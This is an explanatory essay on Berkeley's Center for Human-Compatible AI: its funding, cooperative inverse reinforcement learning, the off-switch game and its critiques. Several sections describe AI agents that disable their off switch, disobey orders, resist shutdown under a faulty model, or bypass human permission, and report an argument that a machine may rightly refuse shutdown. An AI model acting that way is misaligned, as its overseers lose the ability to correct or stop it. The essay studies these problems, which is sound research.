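# What Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI produced: its research, its book and its alumni

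## The center, its funding and how to judge it

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how people can keep control of AI systems even when they become very capable. It opened in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the most widely used AI textbooks. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, a grant announcement from the center's main funder, Open Philanthropy, names seven professors who joined him: Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Cornell and Michigan became the center's two branches, though nearly everything people associate with CHAI came from Berkeley.

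Four years after the launch, Russell (2020) counted nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, five staff and about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, roughly 25 of them PhD students, in *Progress Report 2020*. The center looks about the same size in 2026. In September of that year, CHAI's *Our People* listed ten faculty, three staff, seven research fellows, 30 affiliates and at least 19 doctoral students, one of whom started in fall 2025. The 2026 figures are rough because CHAI does not keep the entries current. One still describes a professor's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming.

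CHAI's research has broadened since 2016. One current fellow works on how models handle unfamiliar inputs, another on the conditions under which advanced planning agents would escape human control, and a third on AI and political economy. A senior scientist designs recommender systems for news. CHAI scheduled its tenth annual workshop for June 2026 and planned for about 250 guests. The call for posters, *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026), lists topics on fifteen lines, one of which combines human-AI collaboration with assistance games, the idea the center became known for.

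### Rewards, and what can go wrong with them

A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Suppose it is cleaning a flat where someone has left a half-finished jigsaw puzzle on the rug. The robot's control program is an agent, something that observes its surroundings and picks actions. Its designer gives it a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, such as one point per gram of dust minus 0.1 points per minute of running. Driving straight across the rug collects 10 grams in 20 minutes and scores 10 − 2 = 8. Steering around the puzzle collects 8 grams in 22 minutes and scores 8 − 2.2 = 5.8. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries routes without being told which to take, adds up the reward for each and shifts toward the ones that scored higher, so it ends up driving over the puzzle.

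The robot has done its job perfectly, but the designer forgot the puzzle. This is misspecification, a mismatch between the objective a machine has and the one people actually hold. Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model: designers fix an objective, assume that it is complete and correct, and build a machine to maximize it. A more capable machine does more damage with the same mistake. Russell's example in the 2020 report is social media, where the algorithms that choose what people see maximize "engagement". He blames them for a drift toward extremes and offers no evidence there for the causal claim, but the example has the same structure as the vacuum cleaner one.

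In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot instead watches the owner clean and looks for a reward function that would make her route the best one. She steers around the puzzle every time, which loses her 2.2 points on the designer's scoring, so if she is acting sensibly she must attach a penalty of more than 2.2 points to running over it. The robot can't tell how much more. It also can't tell whether she wants to save the puzzle or to keep the pieces from clogging the machine, and once the pieces are too big for the nozzle, the robot should act differently depending on which is true. The inference also depends on her acting sensibly. If she takes the detour out of habit, because a chair used to stand there, the robot learns a preference that she doesn't have.

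Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments instead of their behavior. The owner watches recordings of many pairs of runs and picks the better run in each pair. A program then fits a reward function to her picks, usually assuming that her choices are more predictable when the gap in reward is larger. With the standard logistic curve, she picks a run that is 2 points better about 88% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the robot on the fitted reward. Companies have trained chatbots the same way, using two answers to one question instead of two runs. Both methods are forms of reward learning, which means inferring a reward function from what people do, choose or correct.

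CHAI proposed to replace the standard model with what Russell calls a new model, in which the machine's objective is to help people get the future they prefer. The machine starts out uncertain what that future is and treats human behavior as evidence of it. A vacuum cleaner built this way would have a reason to stop at the puzzle and wait for a hint. RLHF only partly follows this model, because the usual version first learns a reward from people and then maximizes it as if it were certainly correct. Russell claims, among other things, that machines built on the new model let people switch them off and are, under some conditions, provably beneficial. Most of the later argument is about those conditions.

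### Who paid

Most of the center's money came from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that now operates as Coefficient Giving (FAR AI, a safety organization founded by a CHAI alumnus, gives both names in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)). It recommended $5,555,550 over five years for the center's launch in August 2016. In 2019 it added $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. In 2021 it renewed its support with $11,955,246 over another five years, a figure it updated in April 2024. The three direct grants total $17.7 million.

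Open Philanthropy also funded CHAI's work through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university research groups. Its reason, given in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, was that academic institutions often find it hard to spend flexibly on technical and administrative help. In July 2017 it gave BERI $403,890 to hire contractors and part-time staff for CHAI and to support BERI's own core staff. In January 2019 it gave another $250,000 for machine learning engineers, after professors and students had persuaded it that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. In November 2019 it gave $705,000 over two years, which let BERI keep those engineers for another year and, according to Open Philanthropy, support CHAI for two.

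In February 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,126,160 through BERI for an in-house computing cluster and a part-time administrator to run it. It intended the next BERI grant, $500,000 over two years, for interns' stipends, software and compute. These grants brought the total to about $3 million through BERI and about $20.7 million overall, or about $2 million a year over the center's first decade. In 2016 Russell had told Open Philanthropy that a fully funded center could grow to spend roughly $7 million a year.

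Other donors gave much less. *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total at nearly $780,000 and that of Effective Altruism Funds at over $120,000 as of June 2022. The same entry puts Open Philanthropy's total at over $17.1 million, about $600,000 below the sum of the direct grants today, probably because of the 2024 update. Small donors gave very little. CHAI's *Spring Donations* (2021) lists $2,330 from Founders Pledge, an adviser to charitable donors, and $17,746 from all other online donors.

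These figures leave out a lot of support that wasn't given to the center. Universities employ the professors, Russell had smaller research grants of his own before CHAI existed, and some students bring fellowships, including a US defense graduate fellowship and one from a cooperative AI program. One funder therefore largely paid for the center as an organization, but for a smaller share of the research.

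It is not publicly known whether Open Philanthropy, the center's main funder, renewed its support when its five-year 2021 grant ended. Its list of Berkeley grants, as of November 2025, shows no direct grant to CHAI after 2021, and no announcement of a renewal in 2026 has been found. This is weak evidence that the support ended, because the 2021 grant was still running in 2025 and any money routed through BERI would be listed under BERI's name. The funder has also supported safety research in individual Berkeley labs without going through the center. The list includes $775,000 for Dragan's InterACT Lab, which works on how AI agents interact with people, and $2,587,634 for computing in the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, a CHAI affiliate.

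### What the money was for

Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for creating a center rather than just funding papers. First, a center would make it easier for researchers curious about AI safety to learn about it, discuss it and perhaps make a career of it. Second, Open Philanthropy expected the center to let people already in the field spend more time on it and do better work. Third, it hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would establish safety research within mainstream machine learning and AI.

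The funder based the grant partly on its impression, from an investigation still in progress, that new academic centers are a very common part of successful efforts to build a field. Russell was another reason, because the funder knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks it worried about. The grant came with a numerical forecast about the center's spending and reputation after two years.

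Only the second aim concerns the research itself, and the funder did not ask for a particular result. The announcement lists topics that the center might take up, such as learning human values from text and video, handling goals like "health" that are only partly defined, and allowing for human inconsistency. Work on assistance games and reward learning fits that list well. The study of adversarial policies, which are opponents trained to make one particular AI player fail, became one of the center's best-known results though it is not on the list. By the funder's criteria, the center would have been a success if it had trained forty good safety researchers, even if it had proved nothing lasting.

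### Four tests

An outsider can judge the center by its papers as well as its people, mainly by asking whether the work was new, whether others used it, whether it changed practice, and whether the center was responsible for it.

Novelty is the easiest to check, by comparing a paper with what came before. Inverse reinforcement learning is older than CHAI, so the center can claim only what it added. Use by others is harder to measure, because a citation can mean that a later researcher built on the method or only mentioned it in a list. Stronger evidence comes when a group with no tie to Berkeley extends the method, reruns the experiment or finds a flaw. The strictest test is whether the companies that train the most capable models, or the people who regulate them, now do something differently as a result. Plenty of good theory fails that test for decades, but it is a fair test for CHAI, which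 set out to redirect the whole field.

The last test is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the center. The paper that introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the first formal assistance game, went online in June 2016, two months before the launch grant. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI* nevertheless counts it among CHAI's most significant achievements. CHAI also deserves only part of the credit for a theorem on how two programs can come to cooperate by inspecting each other. Russell wrote in his 2020 report that Andrew Critch first worked it out at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a separate nonprofit, and carried it through peer review at CHAI.

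CHAI has few independent judges. Founders Pledge recommended the center to its donors, but for CHAI's effect on the field it defers to Daniel Dewey, the Open Philanthropy officer who investigated several of the CHAI grants. Founders Pledge also discloses that Open Philanthropy has made unrelated grants to it. Berkeley staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's announcements before publication. None of this was hidden, but it makes the center, its funder and the adviser closer to one source than three. They are reliable on what CHAI did and when, and on what it hoped to do. People with no stake in the answer provide better evidence of whether any of it mattered.

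### Who counts as a CHAI person

The fourth test is even harder to apply to alumni. In 2020 Russell counted students as alumni if they had significant training from "CHAI or CHAI PIs" (the center's faculty investigators). That is a generous rule, because professors like Abbeel run large groups, and much of those groups' work has nothing to do with safety.

The people on the center's own list are connected to it in different ways. Dorsa Sadigh, listed first among the 2020 alumni, began her doctorate in another Berkeley lab in 2012, connected with CHAI through a collaboration with Dragan, and finished a year after the center opened. Olivia Watkins had two supervisors, Abbeel and Trevor Darrell, and only Abbeel is on CHAI's faculty. Scott Emmons, whom Russell supervised, is listed as an affiliate, not an alumnus. Other affiliates include a former justice of the California Supreme Court, the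 writer of a popular book on AI alignment, and Owain Evans, who leads a separate research group in Berkeley. If one of them does something important, CHAI may have contributed only a desk or a seminar, or nothing.

A name on the list is by itself weak evidence of the center's influence. It also matters who supervised the person, who paid, and above all whether they were interested in safety before they joined the center. Rohin Shah, whom the 2020 report features as a prominent alumnus, began in 2014 on programming languages and moved to CHAI in his fourth year. By CHAI's own account, he was already convinced that safe AI was important when he joined, so the center gets credit for giving him somewhere to work on it, not for the kind of recruitment Open Philanthropy had hoped to fund.

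## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) set out the rules of the first assistance game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint posted in June. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author, was a doctoral student at Berkeley. The university announced the center on 29 August, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Two days later, Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described its focus as value alignment, the problem the June paper had tried to define. The acknowledgments in the current version of the paper list the center, two US defense research programs and the Future of Life Institute. The authors probably added the center when they revised the paper for a conference later that year, since it had not opened in June.

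The idea built on inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell proposed in 1998 and developed with Andrew Ng in 2000. In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues published a model in which a machine helps a person whose goal it can't see. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits Fern's group and the Berkeley group with introducing assistance games independently. The Berkeley group knew of Fern's work by the time it published, and described it as a special case of its own model. Fern's model treats the person as part of the environment, while the Berkeley model treats her as a second player who can change her behavior to help the machine learn.

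The center has a better claim to credit for the two papers that followed. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates the preprint of the off-switch game to 24 November 2016 and that of the obedience paper to 28 May 2017. The same four people wrote the off-switch paper, and they thanked both the center and Open Philanthropy for support.

### A game with one secret

The simplest way to use inverse reinforcement learning would be for the machine to adopt whatever reward function it infers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in this. First, a robot that watched people make coffee in the morning would learn to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective to maximize the person's reward. Second, the method assumes that the person does her task efficiently, as if she were alone, which is a poor way to teach. The robot would learn more if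 she stopped to show it where the spare coffee is.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) handles both flaws by modeling the situation as a game for two players, a human and a robot. The game begins with a random draw of a starting state of the world and a parameter θ, a number or list of numbers that fixes what the human cares about. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only the probabilities used in the draw. At each step, both players see the state, choose an action and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the two actions and θ. Each sees what the other did, and the world moves to a new state. Later rewards count a little less than earlier ones. A solution is a pair of policies, one per player, that gives the highest expected total reward.

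Because the players share a reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by revealing it. Neither player's objective needs a separate term for learning or teaching.

Games in which two players share a payoff but hold different information are in general very hard to solve, and the known algorithms take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses this fact to apply an existing trick, which is to imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a complete table of instructions ("if your θ is this, do that"). The human then follows the instruction for her θ. The coordinator is a single decision maker who can't see the whole state, so the game becomes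 a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Its hidden state is the world state together with θ, so 100 world states and 20 possible values of θ make 2,000 hidden states. It also follows that the robot can discard the history of the game and keep only its current probabilities for θ.

The number of instruction tables makes this solution hard to compute. With 5 human actions and 20 values of θ, there are 5^20 tables, about 95 trillion, for every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by the same group, removed that exponential factor. Using a coordinator also assumes that the players can agree on a scheme before they start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the original paper, called this clearly infeasible in reality and offered the solution as a description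 of the best that a human and a robot could do together.

### Why the best human teaches

A toy example shows how teaching follows from the mathematics. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while the robot watches. Then the robot works alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she acts as if nobody were watching, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is somewhere below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one of each, they are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51, about 4 more than before, although the items she made herself are worth 0.02 less.

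Two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ), and one of each leads to 51, so the mixed demonstration beats two staples when θ exceeds 41/92. By symmetry, it beats two paperclips when θ is below 51/92. A person who ignored the robot would choose the mixture only when θ is exactly one half. The advantage in this example is small, though. If every θ is equally likely, the range where the mixture gives the highest total covers about 11% of people, and the average total across everyone rises by only 0.27 from 69.

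Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching in a simulated grid navigation task. The human steered the robot for the first half of each game, and in the second half the robot started from a random square and steered itself. Each area's value depended on 3 or 10 hidden weights, which the robot inferred with a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared two demonstrators on the same 500 random sets of weights. The "expert" collected as much reward as possible by going straight to the best spot and staying there. The "teacher" gave up some reward to follow a path that better represented the whole map, and in the illustrated case she visited both of the valuable areas.

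The robot learned better from the teacher on all three measures, including regret, which is the reward it lost by not knowing the true weights. Each difference was highly significant (F > 962, p < 0.0001). On the other two measures, the teacher's advantage was larger with 3 weights than with 10, which the researchers took as a sign that fewer weights are easier to teach. They also varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be, and regret was lowest at a middle setting. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many goals that lead to the same perfect path.

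Both demonstrators were programs rather than people, and the one that taught knew which algorithm the robot was running. The F statistics show that the difference was reliable, but not necessarily large. The experiment therefore supports only the narrow claim that teaching beats efficient performance when the demonstrator can work out how to teach. It did not test whether people do so with real robots.

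*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a paper from July 2026, proves a related limit on plain inverse reinforcement learning. If a person's best action under her true goal would also be a best action under some other goal, the robot can't become certain of her true goal by watching her, even if she is perfectly rational. In the simplest case, where both goals have the same single best action, watching her take it teaches the robot nothing about which goal she has. The owner of the jigsaw puzzle is in this position. To show the robot why she steers around the puzzle, she has to do something she wouldn't do if she were alone.

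### The off switch

Russell's standard example of why a machine might resist shutdown is a robot sent to fetch coffee, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot needs no survival instinct, because almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) named the opposite property corrigibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates their definition of a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break. The MIRI group had tried to make an agent corrigible by adjusting its reward function, but the best they found was an agent that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

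*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead makes the robot uncertain about what its action is worth to the human. It is a small assistance game in which each player makes one decision. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can defer by telling her the plan and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

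If the robot doesn't defer, the best it can expect is the larger of E[U], the average value of acting, and 0. That is max(E[U], 0). If it defers to a rational human, she permits the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the payoff in each case is max(U, 0) and the expected payoff is E[max(U, 0)]. Now max(U, 0) is never below U and never below 0, whatever U turns out to be. Its average therefore can't be below E[U] or below 0, which gives

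E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring is never the worse choice, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This is because free information can't hurt a sensible decision maker, and the human's decision whether to switch the robot off gives the robot information about the action.

Suppose a robot assigns a 90% chance to U = +10 and a 10% chance to U = −5. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the human stops the bad action. The difference of 0.5 is the average loss the human prevents.

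The margin exists only because she reacts to U. If the switch instead tripped at random 10% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65, less than the 8.5 for acting, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. A robot that models the human as a source of random interruptions would disable it for the same reason.

People also make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, in either direction, deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 5 × e, or 9 − 9.5e. Deferring stops being the better choice once 9.5e exceeds 0.5, at an error rate of about 5%. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

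They also worked out a smoother version, in which the human is more likely to get a decision wrong when less depends on it. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with U, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to U. The second is the loss from overruling a strong guess at random.

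Overconfident machines are hard to correct, but designers can't fix this simply by making them very uncertain. In the simulations in "The Off-Switch Game", the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty than that made it safer to switch off but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

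The robot's certainty matters even more than the human's mistakes. With the same payoffs of +10 and −5, if the robot assigns probability p to the action being good, acting is worth 15p − 5 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 10p, so deferring is better by 5(1 − p). If the human errs with probability e, deferring is better than acting only when e is below (1 − p)/(1 + p).

| Chance that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Margin | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
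|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 8.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 9.85 | 9.9 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 9.985 | 9.99 | 0.005 | 0.05% |

As a robot learns from people, it moves down this table. At 99.9% it defers only to someone who makes fewer than one mistake in two thousand decisions. Researchers at MIRI turned this into a general objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. People would like to tell a machine to let them shut it down because they know something about its true goal that it doesn't. But the machine can do better by watching them until it has learned whatever they know. After that, an attempt to switch it off gives it no new information, so it no longer has that reason to defer.

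In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander sums up the dispute with an imaginary AI whose makers are delighted that it pursues their preferences. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color and is unsure only about the color. It is uncertain, as the theory requires, but not about whether to make paperclips at all, which matters more.

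Defenders of assistance games reply that a machine that has learned what people want may be right to refuse to be switched off, just as parents are right not to leave when an angry toddler wants them gone. This reply works if what the machine has learned is true. The central problem is therefore a machine that has finished learning and is wrong, such as the paperclip AI.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They named an important limitation of their game, that the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, they wrote, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same point, that deference depends on both what else the machine can find out and how accurate its probabilities are.

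### When the machine's model is wrong

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives an order from a human in each of many rounds. After each order, the robot updates its estimate of her preferences and decides whether to obey. If she is perfectly rational, the best robot always obeys. If she isn't, a robot that acts on its estimate can do better by sometimes disobeying than by following every order. In the long run, it obeys only when her order is the best one. The worse her judgment, the more the robot can eventually gain by acting on its estimate, but it learns more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence of her preferences.

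All this assumes that the robot's model of people is right. In simulations, some robots had the wrong list of features, the things a person might care about. Those with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they should have been but still outperformed blindly obedient robots. Those with missing features were less obedient than they should have been and could do worse than robots that just followed orders.

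One of their examples shows how serious the effects of a bad model can be. Suppose the robot's model scores three available actions as −s, 0 and +s, where s depends on the preferences it infers. Unless s is zero, meaning the human values all three equally, one of the outer actions scores higher than the middle one. If she orders the middle action, the robot won't obey, however often she repeats the order, because under its model she would always prefer another action. If the middle action is shutting down, she can't use the off switch to stop the robot.

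Milli and colleagues suggested giving robots models that are too rich rather than too simple, and starting with a trial period. In their simulation, the robot obeyed all of its first ten orders, then checked whether its model would have led it to obey each one when it was first given. If not, the model was missing something, and the robot kept obeying. This recovered most of the loss caused by a bad model, though the simulated humans were again noisy in exactly the way the robot assumed. They wanted robots to decide for themselves in the long term and to err on the side of obedience until then. Russell warned in his 2020 report on the center that if disobedience makes a system perform better, economic pressure will tend to produce systems that sometimes ignore their users.

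*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a critique that MIRI funded, challenged the assumption directly. In Ryan Carey's game, the robot has a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. Each value of θ is equally likely, and only the human knows which is true. In one game out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot's copy of the reward function is 2 + 52θ. That robot expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54, so it takes it no matter what the human says. The error and θ = 1 coincide in 5% of games, which lowers the human's average reward by 2.5 per game. The other 95% can add at most 1.9 to that average, so the human loses on average whatever she does.

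A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects more reward from carrying on. It is uncertain about θ, as the theory requires, and treats the human's orders as evidence about θ, but no evidence about θ can reveal the wrong sign. Hard-wiring the robot to obey the instruction does help, because the human can then order the safe action, shut the robot down if it goes the other way, and get an average reward of 0.9. But the robot will avoid the place where the button works if it can find a way around it. Carey tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. With a large reward, it shut down every time and produced nothing. When the reward exactly matched what the robot would lose by shutting down, its behavior depended on whether avoiding the button slightly lowered or slightly raised its total reward.

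He also found a flaw in the trial period. A robot might be unable to tell a better action from a worse one, and always perform the worse. Because the two look the same to it, it sees the human choose the action it predicted every time, and it passes the test. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will never follow the instruction to shut down.

Carey's argument is hard to fault, because an off switch is needed when something else has gone wrong, and the off-switch theorem assumes that nothing relevant has. In the running example, suppose the action has a 50% chance of being good but the robot's faulty prior puts it at 99.9%. If the human errs 1% of the time, the robot acts on its own and gets an average payoff of 2.5, when deferring to her would have given it about 4.9. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system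 contains large errors, and that the system has no incentive to remove. He rejected the claim that uncertainty is enough, but he thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework.

CHAI has conceded this point. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which the center lists among its outputs, cites Carey for the finding that a machine may still resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward is badly specified. Russell called the off-switch game a partial solution in the same year. He wrote that a machine with a wrong prior could come to believe incorrectly that it knew human preferences perfectly, and could then resist shutdown. He still thought that the off-switch paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem and had made it easier to identify the assumptions the result depends on. Carey's critique is good evidence for the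 second claim, since he could point to the exact assumption that fails.

### When the machine knows more than the human

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, an assumption that is least plausible for the machines people worry about most. Garber, Subramani and colleagues at CHAI, including Russell, dropped it in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024).

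In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has code that is equally likely to be written for version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code has a payoff of 0, and running it has these payoffs.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
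| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, she learns nothing about the code from a request. The average payoff of running it is −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. Over the four equally likely cases, that comes to (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then knows from a request that the code is new, so she can correctly refuse on 1.0 and agree on 2.0. The payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and the best possible assistant bypasses even a perfectly rational human half the time.

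The original result holds when the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, because it can then always defer without loss. When the human knows nothing that the assistant doesn't, the assistant never needs to defer. Between these extremes, deference doesn't rise steadily as the human learns more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asked when the human could see only the first digit of the version number, but stopped asking about one kind of code when she could see the whole number. Better communication can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which giving the assistant a single extra message to send turns it from one that always defers into one that almost never does.

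In these games the assistant avoids the switch for the human's benefit, and she ends up better off. But this means that even an assistant with the right goal won't reliably leave the switch alone, and an outside observer who sees one bypass it can't easily tell whether it is well designed or dangerous. Garber and colleagues still assumed that the game has one round, the human is rational, and asking her doesn't reduce the payoff. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave had shown in 2022 that the original result depends on the last assumption. In the running example, the whole benefit of asking is 0.5, so asking isn't worthwhile if it reduces the payoff by more than that.

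### Who has used the ideas

Other theorists began reworking the off-switch game almost immediately. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast it in the standard form for games where players lack information. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls that version rigorous but artificial, rebuilds the game around the messages the human sends, and proves that the human has no reason to lie. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025) models shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, with extra moves that let the robot block its own shutdown or cause it.

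Some later work keeps the game but drops the original solution. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds its proofs on an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, but gets corrigibility by ranking safety goals above the task instead of relying on uncertainty about what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts an ordinary goal into one that accepts updates, and presents the off-switch game as an alternative approach. *The Oversight Game* addresses the related question of when to call on a human whose attention is limited. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) argues that human override is a cost to an AI agent whatever its goal, and treats the off-switch result as the strongest available reply. The obedience paper has drawn less attention. One of its more recent citations is in *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark of robots that refuse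 instructions.

This work passes the test of use by others, at least among theorists, who have found flaws in it and built on it for nine years. That is weaker evidence that anyone builds machines this way. Meanwhile, people have begun to test shutdown on real systems. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of AI agents at work into shutdown tests, cites the off-switch literature alongside a 2026 paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues on frontier models that resist shutdown when their tasks are incomplete.

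The off-switch theorem covers a machine that already maximizes expected human benefit under a sensible prior. Companies get their most capable systems from large-scale training, which searches for a program that scores well. No engineer writes in an explicit objective or a probability distribution over what people want, so the theorem has nothing definite to apply to. For this reason, some alignment researchers who think assistance games are the right description of a helpful machine still don't work on them.

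## Making assistance games work in practice

An engineer could still write the objective into a machine by hand, as people do for game-playing programs, but would then have to solve the assistance game. For most of the center's history, nobody could solve one larger than a toy problem. The robot's best move depends on the probability it assigns to each goal the human might have. It must also plan for how the human's next action will change those probabilities, and for what it should do then.

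The number of beliefs a robot can hold grows very quickly with the number of possible goals. If the robot rounds each probability to the nearest tenth, it can hold about 20 million beliefs when there are 20 possible goals and about 8 billion when there are 40. It needs a plan for each belief in every state of the world.

Planning programs usually work backward from the end of a task with a Bellman update, which computes the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. The generalized update that Malik and colleagues published in 2018 removed the search through the coordinator's instruction tables, but planners still had to plan over beliefs. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac judge that this is still too slow while a robot is working, even after an exponential reduction in computation. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein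 and colleagues (2025) place the 2018 work among a few studies with about ten or fewer goals, small two-dimensional grids and unrealistic tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

### A cook who teaches

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaced the perfectly rational human of the original solution with a model from the psychology of teaching. The researchers all worked at Berkeley, and the center helped fund the research. The human in their model usually picks the better action but makes more mistakes when two actions are close in value. An action's value includes what it will lead the robot to believe, so she has a reason to teach (she is "pedagogic"). The robot takes this into account and interprets her actions as partly intended to teach it (it is "pragmatic").

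The definition is circular, because the chance that she takes an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on that chance. Fisac and colleagues looked for a point where the two are consistent, and computed it at each step, working backward from the end of the task.

They tried the method in a simulated kitchen. The human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad, and she can't tell it otherwise. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, the human waits. A robot that assumes she is acting as if it already knew her goal never works out that she wants soup. Given the same actions, the pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and it finishes the soup.

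They then ran the kitchen task with four recipes and measured how often the team cooked the right one. The parameter β sets how rational the human is. When she chooses between an action sure to succeed and one sure to fail, she picks the successful one 73% of the time at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 5.

| Human's rationality | Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Teaching human, pragmatic robot |
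|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

These humans were programs, and in the right-hand column they taught exactly as the robot expected. Real people may not teach at all, or may use a different convention. In an example from the paper, a person has a blue button and a red button and wants the robot to fetch a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for blue is the obvious code, but pressing blue for red works equally well if both sides expect it, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

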